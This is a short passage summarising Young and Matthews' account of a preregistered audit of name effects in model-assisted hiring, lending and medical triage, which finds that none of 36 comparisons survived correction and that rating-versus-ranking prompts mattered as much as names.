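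Young and Matthews describe Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned name comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. Whether the prompt asked the model to rate applicants or rank them had effects about as large as those of the names. An audit of ratings may therefore be weak evidence about a tool that ranks people, and Young and Matthews recommend testing each configuration in use.
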